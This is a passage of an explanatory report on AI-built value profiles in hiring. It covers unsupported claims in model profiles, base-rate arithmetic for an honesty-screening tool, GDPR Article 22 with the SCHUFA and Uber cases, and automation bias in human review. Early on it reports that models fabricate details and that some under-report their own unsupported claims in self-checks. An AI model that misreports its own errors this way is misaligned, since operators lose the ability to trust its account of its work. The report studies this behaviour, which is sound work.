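| Grounded | The person said it | Enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the person said | May be a night owl, after watching anime until 4am | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Based on a group the person belongs to | Has a modern, functional flat, because software engineers do | 10.5% |
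| Fabricated | Based on nothing | Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | 31.1% |

The last two groups together made up 41.6% of claims on average. The share was 35.1% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 48.7% for the worst, Qwen3-8B. A human who checked 400 of the labels without seeing the judge's decision agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

The 41.6% figure counts all unsupported claims, including any that happened to be true of the fictional person, so it can't be read as the share of a typical value profile that is false. Some tasks also practically required the models to invent details. When models described a home they knew nothing about, 57.8% of their claims were unsupported, compared with 27.0% when they chose a gift. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge faulted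 just 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims. A tool that asks only for inferences should therefore have a much lower rate than 41.6%. The danger is greater when an operator builds profiles from text a chatbot wrote for another purpose, such as a letter of recommendation.

Unsupported claims can also pile up. In a small trial, models updated their notes on two fictional people over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 by the end. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described their first leisure trip to a big city. The instructions encouraged this growth by telling the models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, but the researchers found no case of a model dropping an inference because of a contradiction.

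The researchers had each model label the claims in its own answers. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 48.7% as unsupported. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its own claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer problems tended to have more of them (a correlation of −0.60), although with so few models the true relationship could be close to zero. Either way, a low self-reported error rate is no reason to choose one vendor's model over another's.

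Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Given one answer with an above-average share of unsupported claims and one with a below-average share, most models' own labels ranked the two correctly more than 75% of the time, while chance would give 50%. An operator could use such rankings to decide which profiles a person should review first.

### Most flags can be wrong even if the tool is good

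Suppose the vendor has solved all these problems and can tell who really places little value on honesty. In its tests, the tool catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Suppose also that 2% of the employer's 100,000 applicants have the trait.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places little value on honesty | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Does not have this trait | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
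| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 people whom the tool flags, only 1,800 have the trait. That is about 27%, so nearly three out of four rejection emails go to the wrong person. This happens because there are 49 times as many people without the trait as with it, and 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a small one. In general, if *b* is the share of applicants with the trait (the base rate), *c* the share of them that the tool catches, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

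share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

which here is 0.018 ÷ 0.067, or 0.27.

The vendor's claim of 95% accuracy is also true, but overall accuracy is close to useless for a rare trait. The tool classifies 1,800 + 93,100 = 94,900 applicants correctly. A tool that never flagged anyone would classify 98,000 correctly, making it 98% accurate.

A vendor can also get an impressive figure by testing on an unrealistic mix of people. In a test on 500 people with the trait and 500 without, the tool makes 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. That share is so high only because half the people tested have the trait. The employer therefore has to estimate the base rate among its own applicants, which is hard. If the base rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, only 8% of flags are right, while if it is 10%, two thirds are.

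A flag still raises the chance that an applicant has the trait from 2% to 27%. That might justify an extra interview question, but hardly an automatic rejection. Whether human reviewers could tell which 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged applicants have the trait is a separate question.

The 90% and 5% rates are also optimistic. Suppose the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with how much people really value honesty, which is typical of the personality studies above. If both follow a bell curve and the 2,000 applicants who value honesty least are the ones with the trait, then flagging the 6,700 lowest scorers would catch only about 420 of them, so about 6% of the flags would be right.

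### Moving the threshold

The employer can reduce false flags by lowering the threshold, but the tool then misses more of the people it is supposed to find. The middle row below is the original example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Flag scores below | Share with the trait caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
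|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1% | 1,200 | 980 | 55% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 30 | 97% | 12% | 1,940 | 11,760 | 14% |

Moving the threshold from 20 to 30 finds another 140 people with the trait but wrongly flags another 6,860. Moving it from 20 to 10 spares 3,920 people a false flag but misses another 600 with the trait. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a flag leads only to a reference check, the employer may accept many false ones. If it leads to a rejection that nobody reviews, even the strictest threshold in the table wrongly rejects 980 people.

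Changing the threshold cannot make a mediocre tool good. For nine out of ten flags to be right while the tool still catches 90% of people with the trait, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of people without it, roughly 25 times fewer than it does now.

### Counting errors by group

The 5% is an average, and the rate can differ widely between groups. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants write in their second language, and the tool classifies their shorter, plainer answers as evasive. The trait is equally common among these applicants and the rest, and the tool detects 90% of the people who have it in each group.

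| | Applicants | Share without the trait wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 10,000 | 14% | 1,372 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 4% | 3,528 | 31% |
| All applicants | 100,000 | 5% | 4,900 | 27% |

An honest applicant writing in a second language is three and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as any other honest applicant. The employer would not notice this from the totals, which are the same as before.

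Some evidence suggests that real systems treat groups differently. In *The Personalization Mirage*, a third of the fictional people fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and another third defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. All 12 models made unsupported claims more often about those who fitted a stereotype (44.8% of claims overall) than about those who defied one (37.0%). These figures count unsupported claims, not false ones, and a stereotype is more likely to be false of someone who defies it, so the second group's profiles weren't necessarily more accurate. In *Whose Values?*, adjusting the model to individual raters helped more for men and for Republicans, which suggests that the consensus labels had suited them less well.

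The employer can't always make every measure equal across groups. If 1% of one group and 4% of another have the trait, a tool with the same error rates for both can be right in 15% of its flags for the first group and 43% for the second. Making those two figures equal would require different error rates for each group. If the tool is used to reject people, the most important figure to equalise is probably the share of honest applicants it flags, because that is the risk each honest applicant faces.

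The employer can't find any of these errors in its ordinary hiring records, because it rejects everyone who is flagged and never learns which of them would have been honest cashiers. To find out, it has to let a random sample of applicants, including flagged ones, continue whatever their score, and have people who don't know the scores assess their honesty by other means. The sample also has to include enough people from each group. Among 50 honest second-language writers, a false-flag rate of 14% means seven false flags and a rate of 4% means two, a difference that chance alone could produce. Among 500, the same rates mean 70 and 20 false flags, a difference that chance alone is very unlikely to produce.

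## Working out which decisions must wait for a person

The tool in the hiring example flags 6,700 applicants, 4,900 of them wrongly. The employer could have a recruiter look at each flagged application before rejecting anyone, or it could send the rejections straight away and look again only when someone complains. Suppose one in twenty of the wrongly flagged applicants complains, and every complaint succeeds. The second method then reverses 245 rejections and leaves 4,655 people wrongly rejected. Most of those people wouldn't know there was anything to complain about, since the email doesn't mention a score.

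Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer in the EU normally has to use the first method. But the article has exceptions, other jurisdictions have different rules, and the European Commission wants to change the article's wording.

### From a French law of 1978

Limits on automated decisions about people are older than the classifiers they now govern. When a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour, France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing it on automated processing that defined the person's "profile or personality". Public authorities and private bodies could use such processing, but not as their only basis. An employer could therefore consult a computer-generated profile of an applicant, as long as the decision also rested on something else.

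The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a version of the softer rule to all member states. It gave performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples of what software might evaluate about a person, and an honesty score would have fitted easily among them. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the basic idea in Article 22 but no longer limited it to software that evaluates personal characteristics.

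### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to have software alone make certain decisions about them, whether or not it uses a profile. It covers decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough.

In the hiring example, the rejection is clearly a decision. Storing a score of 14 in a database that nobody consults probably isn't one, although the Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly.

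A decision is solely automated if no human takes a meaningful part in it. People chose the honesty tool, wrote its code and set the threshold at 20, but this doesn't count as taking part in the decision because none of them assessed the individual applicant. A manager who approves a list of 6,700 names without opening any of the files doesn't take a meaningful part either. For a review to count, the reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to change the outcome.

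A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as the end of a contract or the loss of a state benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities suggested asking whether the decision could seriously affect a person's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The employer's rejection emails are very close to the recruitment example.

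Most personalisation falls below this level. The authorities thought most targeted advertising does too, but that an advert can have a significant effect when it exploits someone's weak position. Their example was a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans.

The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the article uses the word "right". The authorities also rejected the reading that it protects only people who object. If applicants had to object first, the article would do little for people who don't know that software rejected them.

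### When a score is already a decision

The Court adopted this interpretation in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks and other businesses. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA revealed the score and described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

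A German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a person's credit score could be a decision under Article 22. The Court ruled that it is if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it starts, carries out or ends a contract with that person. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score largely settled the outcome before a bank employee became involved.

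The Court was also worried that two companies could split one automated decision between them and leave the person without an explanation from either. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing and owed no explanation. The bank would owe one, but often couldn't give it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling matters for companies that sell value profiles. Suppose the vendor of the honesty tool keeps its own scores of applicants and sells them to many employers. If those employers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor can't avoid Article 22 on the grounds that the employers sent the rejections. An employer also can't avoid it simply by ranking applicants instead of flagging them, because if recruiters open only the top 500 of 100,000 files, the ranking has effectively rejected everyone else.

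The Court didn't settle how strongly the third party must rely on the score. Refusal in almost every case is enough, but the Court didn't say whether the same applies if recruiters reject 70% of the people with low scores after reading their applications. Those recruiters may be relying on the score, or they may have reached the same conclusion independently. The employer can start by comparing that rate with how often recruiters reject similar applications when they don't know the score.

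### The exceptions and their minimum safeguards

Article 22 allows a significant decision to be fully automated only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. An organisation that uses an exception can therefore act on a decision first and have someone review it later if the affected person asks.

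Applicants can't freely consent to the honesty tool, so the contract exception is more promising for the employer. In their 2018 guidelines, the authorities discuss a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. They accept that fully automated removal of irrelevant applications may be necessary to draw up a shortlist, because the employer may otherwise be unable to find suitable candidates.

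That example concerns *irrelevant* applications, such as one for a lorry driver's job from a person without a driving licence. An employer with 100,000 applicants could reasonably cite it, but a low honesty score doesn't make an application irrelevant, especially when nearly three out of four flags are wrong. Under the guidelines, automation also isn't necessary if another effective method would be less intrusive, and the employer can reduce the number of applications by checking qualifications. The exception might therefore cover the driving licence filter, but probably not the honesty threshold.

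The rules are stricter for special category data, such as data revealing someone's religion or politics. Even if one of the three exceptions applies, a solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could protect the applicant who wrote about miscounting donations at a mosque, if that answer lowered their score.

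### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest fine so far for breaking Article 22 concerns Uber drivers in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered what Uber told drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automatic disconnection from the platform. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

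In response to the complaint, the AP fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. On 17 August 2026, it fined Uber another €824,990,000 for the automated decisions, and it made that fine public four days later.

The decision covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. If it flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, or permanent deactivation if they persisted. Deactivated drivers couldn't accept rides or earn money through Uber.

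Some of these suspicions involved guesses about a driver's state of mind. Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that the software looked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to inflate fares, or who accepted trips without intending to complete them. Location data can show that a driver accepted a trip and never arrived, but not as easily whether the driver intended this from the start or had a flat tyre.

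The AP found that Uber broke the ban on fully automated decisions and gave drivers less information about those decisions than Article 13 of the GDPR requires. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarised both findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The AP has not said how much of the fine is for each finding, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

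The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." "First" matters because Uber's defence is partly that drivers could get help afterwards. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it didn't make them permanent without human review.

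The AP's most serious factual claim is that software alone permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, and the appeal will have to resolve that dispute. But Uber did not deny in its public reply that software imposed the temporary suspensions, so the argument over those is more likely to be about whether a short loss of income is significant and whether an exception applied.

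Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many people the software suspended over five years, and the AP hasn't published a total. The number of people affected could still matter on appeal, because authorities must consider it when they set a fine under the GDPR. The maximum fine was 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and the AP chose roughly 1.85%.

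The appeal was still pending as of 8 October 2026. Sterling notes that the fines European authorities announce are often reduced or overturned after years of appeals. The decision is therefore good evidence of how regulators now interpret Article 22, but the courts may disagree. According to the AP, Uber has stopped the practices.

### Other rules on human involvement

Other laws give people less protection than Article 22 in some respects and more in others. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and Colorado has passed a law on it. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps such as Uber, and Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems.

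| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must take a meaningful part, unless an exception applies | Human review on request if the organisation relies on a contract or consent | Applies since May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | No person needed, unless the decision uses special category data | Human review on request | In force since February 2026 |
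| California's rules | No person needed, but people can often opt out | A business can offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | No person needed | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | A person must decide to restrict, suspend or close an account | Human review on request | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
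| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, but need not approve every decision | No separate right to review | Applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |

UK law now generally allows automated decisions, so a British employer may send automatic rejections without meeting one of the three GDPR exceptions. The employer still needs a legal ground for using the data, and it can't use the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests" for such decisions. It must also inform applicants and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to special category data, which includes data about religious beliefs, so an applicant who mentioned a mosque may have more protection than one who mentioned a supermarket.

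Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful has to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can issue further rules on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition may change without a new Act of Parliament.

California's definition is more concrete. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the employer's recruiters meet all three conditions, the honesty tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions. If they don't, the employer must tell applicants about the tool beforehand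 and, in principle, let them opt out.

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out in hiring if it uses the technology solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. The employer in the example can't show that its tool works, but it could instead avoid offering the opt-out by letting rejected applicants appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Under either exception, a Californian applicant can be rejected before any person has looked at the application.

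In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions.

The Platform Work Directive is the strictest of these rules. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, and any other equally harmful decision. A platform can't avoid this by getting the worker's consent or arguing that automation is necessary for the contract. If Uber's software suspended a driver for two days for suspected fraud, the driver could rely on this rule in any member state that has written it into national law, without proving that the suspension is "similarly significant".

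Such a strict rule may be too slow in an emergency. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, the platform should act within minutes, and software is faster than a queue of human reviewers. But a platform that operates all night can also employ reviewers all night, and could send them the most urgent reports first. The cost of those reviewers is easier to justify when the alternative is suspending people automatically because of a rating.

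Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. Systems that filter job applications are on the high-risk list. One trained supervisor who watches the whole system could satisfy Article 14 even if nobody reads thousands of individual rejections before they go out. An employer that complies with Article 14 can therefore still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

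These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments to the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the package as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The duties will now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Article 22, which already applies to hiring tools.

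### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, would change the GDPR and several other laws. It includes a new version of the first two paragraphs of Article 22, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces alongside amendments. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new version would state that an organisation may make such decisions, but only in those same three situations.

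The more important change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", that is, even if a human could have made it.

The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty, which has some merit. A human could, at some expense, make almost any decision that software makes. If that possibility always ruled out automation, the contract exception would almost never apply, and an online lender that promises an answer within a minute could never rely on it. The proposal also leaves Article 22(3) unchanged, so people could still obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

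But the change would do more than clarify the current rule. The 2018 guidelines already accept that automation can be necessary when human review is impractical, as in the example with tens of thousands of applications. Under the new wording, an employer with 40 applicants could also claim that automation is necessary, because it must decide whom to hire before it can sign a contract. It would no longer matter that its three recruiters had time to read every application. The Commission's explanatory text says organisations should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods, but not that they should compare those methods with human review.

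European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, opposes the change because it regards Article 22 as a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions. In practice, the proposal would mean that a person reviews many decisions only on request instead of beforehand. That could be fair if the people affected knew about the software and most mistakes came to light through complaints. In the hiring example, the 4,655 people who never complain would get no review.

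The Council, which represents the member states, at first moved away from the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the change to Article 22 had disappeared from a draft of the first compromise text. EDRi's longer *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) welcomed the deletions in the draft but warned that other risks remained. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, criticised the Council's overall approach, complaining in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

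Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 179-page text that marks every change to the Commission's proposal. Readers can check the Council's current position on Article 22 in that text, document 14756/26, because the early deletion may not have survived the months of negotiation that followed.

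The October text would loosen the GDPR elsewhere. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that it would expressly let organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of a legitimate interest rather than consent. This could make value classifiers easier to build, but a legitimate interest is not one of the three situations in which Article 22 allows a solely automated decision.

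Parliament hasn't adopted a position yet, and it can't negotiate with the Council until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026, which largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since had to deal with more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Cornelißen, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to settle its position around February 2027.

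The organisation that brought the Uber drivers' complaint signed a coalition appeal on 19 November 2026, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), which urges legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification. The Commission's wording is still a proposal, so employers remain subject to the present Article 22 until the institutions agree on a new text.

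### Choosing when a person must look

An operator can sort its decisions by how much harm a mistake would do before anyone could correct it. It also has to consider whether the affected person would know about the mistake. The table follows the current GDPR, and its last column shows where different uses of software in the hiring example belong.

| When a person looks | When this is appropriate | Other examples | Hiring example |
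|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | A mistake could cost someone a job, home, credit or income, and no exception in Article 22 clearly applies | Closing a driver's account for low ratings; refusing a tenant because of a value profile | Rejecting an applicant who scores below 20 for honesty |
| On request, soon afterwards | The effect is significant, but an exception applies, the person learns about the decision at once, and the operator can still reverse it | An online lender's automatic refusal because the applicant's income is too low for the loan | Rejecting an applicant who lacks a licence that the job legally requires |
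| No individual review | The effect is minor, or the person can easily undo it | A chatbot's tone; the order of articles in a news app | Letting an applicant who scores 20 or more continue to the normal selection process |

A decision can move to a different row when the operator uses the same score differently. If a flag only prompts the interviewer to ask one more question about honesty, nobody needs to review the flag in advance, because the interviewer will hear the applicant's answer before deciding. If the employer interviews only 500 people and uses the flags to choose them, someone does need to review the flags in advance.

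Review on request also works only if the operator can still reverse the decision. If the employer fills the last vacancy on Monday and reads a rejected applicant's complaint on Friday, the reviewer may agree with the applicant but have no job to offer. The employer would have to keep some places open until the deadline for complaints, or review the rejections before filling the last place.

To review the honesty threshold's results beforehand, recruiters have to read 6,700 applications. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,117 hours, or 28 weeks of full-time work for one person. If the employer lowers the threshold from 20 to 10, the tool flags 2,180 people and the work falls to about nine weeks, but the tool misses more people with the trait. An employer that can't spare even nine weeks can still use the licence filter, but it shouldn't reject anyone because of an honesty score.

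## Setting up a human review that can change the outcome

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has recruiters read all 6,700 flagged applications before it rejects anyone, and the recruiters do fairly well. They clear 60% of the 4,900 applicants the tool flagged wrongly and 10% of the 1,800 it flagged correctly.

| | False flags | Correct flags | Total | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
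| Before the review | 4,900 | 1,800 | 6,700 | 27% |
| Recruiters clear | 2,940 | 180 | 3,120 | |
| Employer still rejects | 1,960 | 1,620 | 3,580 | 45% |

By reading for 1,117 hours, the recruiters spare 2,940 people a wrongful rejection. That is 23 minutes of work for each person spared, which seems reasonable. But 55% of the remaining rejections are still wrong, because the tool gave the recruiters so many false flags. For nine out of ten rejections to be right, the recruiters would have to clear 96% of the false flags without clearing any more of the correct ones.

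Even 60% may be optimistic, since the recruiters read the same few answers as the tool. They can notice that it misread a sentence or treated silence about honesty as evidence against the applicant, but they probably can't tell from three paragraphs how much a stranger values honesty. Knowing that the software flagged the applicant may also affect how they read the answers.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an omission error, people fail to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. For example, a recruiter makes a commission error by rejecting a flagged applicant whose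 answer describes owning up to an expensive mistake.

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An employer can easily discourage corrections by accident, for instance by letting reviewers confirm a rejection with one click but requiring a written explanation to clear an applicant.

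People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore software that is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A good review has to avoid both mistakes, so telling recruiters to be sceptical isn't enough.

### Experiments with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which disguised the study's purpose and showed which participants weren't paying attention.

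Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose more from one racial group than the other. The table shows how often they favoured the white candidates for well-paid jobs such as construction manager. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models ranked similar résumés.

| Recommendations | How often the software favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
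|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. When the software recommended only one group, they resisted a little but still followed it about nine times out of ten. The recommendations also influenced participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

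The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters, and the four candidates were equally good, so following the software never meant choosing a worse one. Participants may have used its recommendation as a tie-breaker. Someone with clear evidence against a recommendation might resist it more. But recruiters who review honesty flags will often have little evidence either way, so many of their cases will resemble ties.

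The study also gives weak support for bias training. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. But in the paper, none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They used the results to train software to predict how well someone would do. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and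 a "fair" version left them out.

They then showed 12 pairs of these people to each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some chose alone and others saw grades from one of the two versions. The researchers told those who saw grades which version they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

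This time, people didn't follow the software closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. They were as likely to follow the generic version, which discriminated in favour of men, as the fair one. Without the software, they had somewhat favoured women. With the generic version, they discriminated against women. The fair version removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality.

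Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the discriminatory version still changed whom they chose, so a reviewer who often disagrees with software can still pass on its bias. The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell why one group copied the recommendations and the other mostly didn't. The professionals had more experience, saw a grade for each characteristic, and compared applicants who really differed.

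In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) offer more encouraging evidence from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters look for people to contact about vacancies. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates, and the recruiter can check or skip this list before searching the database. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each group of candidates, they divided the chance that a woman in the database was included by the chance that a man was, so 1 means equal chances and lower figures mean women are underrepresented.

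| Group of candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted | 0.79 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters' choices from the list were more balanced than the list itself, which suggests that people can correct some of a system's bias. The gap between the last two rows is weaker evidence, because recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to the industry, and the software's own recommendations were also slightly more balanced for the jobs where they used it. The figures don't show whether the people contacted suited the jobs, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

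The Jobindex recruiters also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They saw search results without candidates' names, photos or gender. If they disliked the recommendations, they could look for other candidates, while someone reviewing a flag can usually only accept or reject it.

### The Dutch guidance

The AP, the Dutch authority that fined Uber, published guidance on human intervention in July 2025. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it said the intervention should contribute to the decision and not just be symbolic. A review that meets that standard keeps the decision outside the ban in Article 22.

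The AP's consultation draft from March, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers four subjects: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version keeps all four, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

The draft's discussion of people starts with what a human can consider that software can't. If a warehouse's software marks an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, a manager may know that the employee was at the dentist. Reviewers therefore need access to information beyond the software's input, and permission to use it. They also need to understand roughly how the software reaches its results. Otherwise, they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge whether it was right.

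In one of the AP's examples, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but software has scored the candidate 9 for leadership based on their writing style. The interviewer starts to doubt their judgement, because a precise number is easier to defend than an impression from a conversation. A score of 14 from the honesty tool could have the same effect on a recruiter, even if the recruiter has better evidence than the software.

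Under technology and design, the AP warns that whatever reviewers see first can anchor how they interpret everything they read afterwards. A red risk score suggests guilt, and a bare figure such as 0.5 means little without an explanation of what it measures and how it compares with other people's scores. The AP also suggests ways to keep the work from becoming routine, such as giving reviewers some cases without the software's output and adding randomly chosen people whom the software didn't select.

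The draft's section on process covers time, authority and support. It sets no minimum review time, since that depends on the decision, but warns against daily targets. Reviewers must also be free in practice to disagree with the system. The AP cites a Polish employment service whose handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made to a jobseeker's profile. Staff rarely overrode the software because they feared punishment for mistakes.

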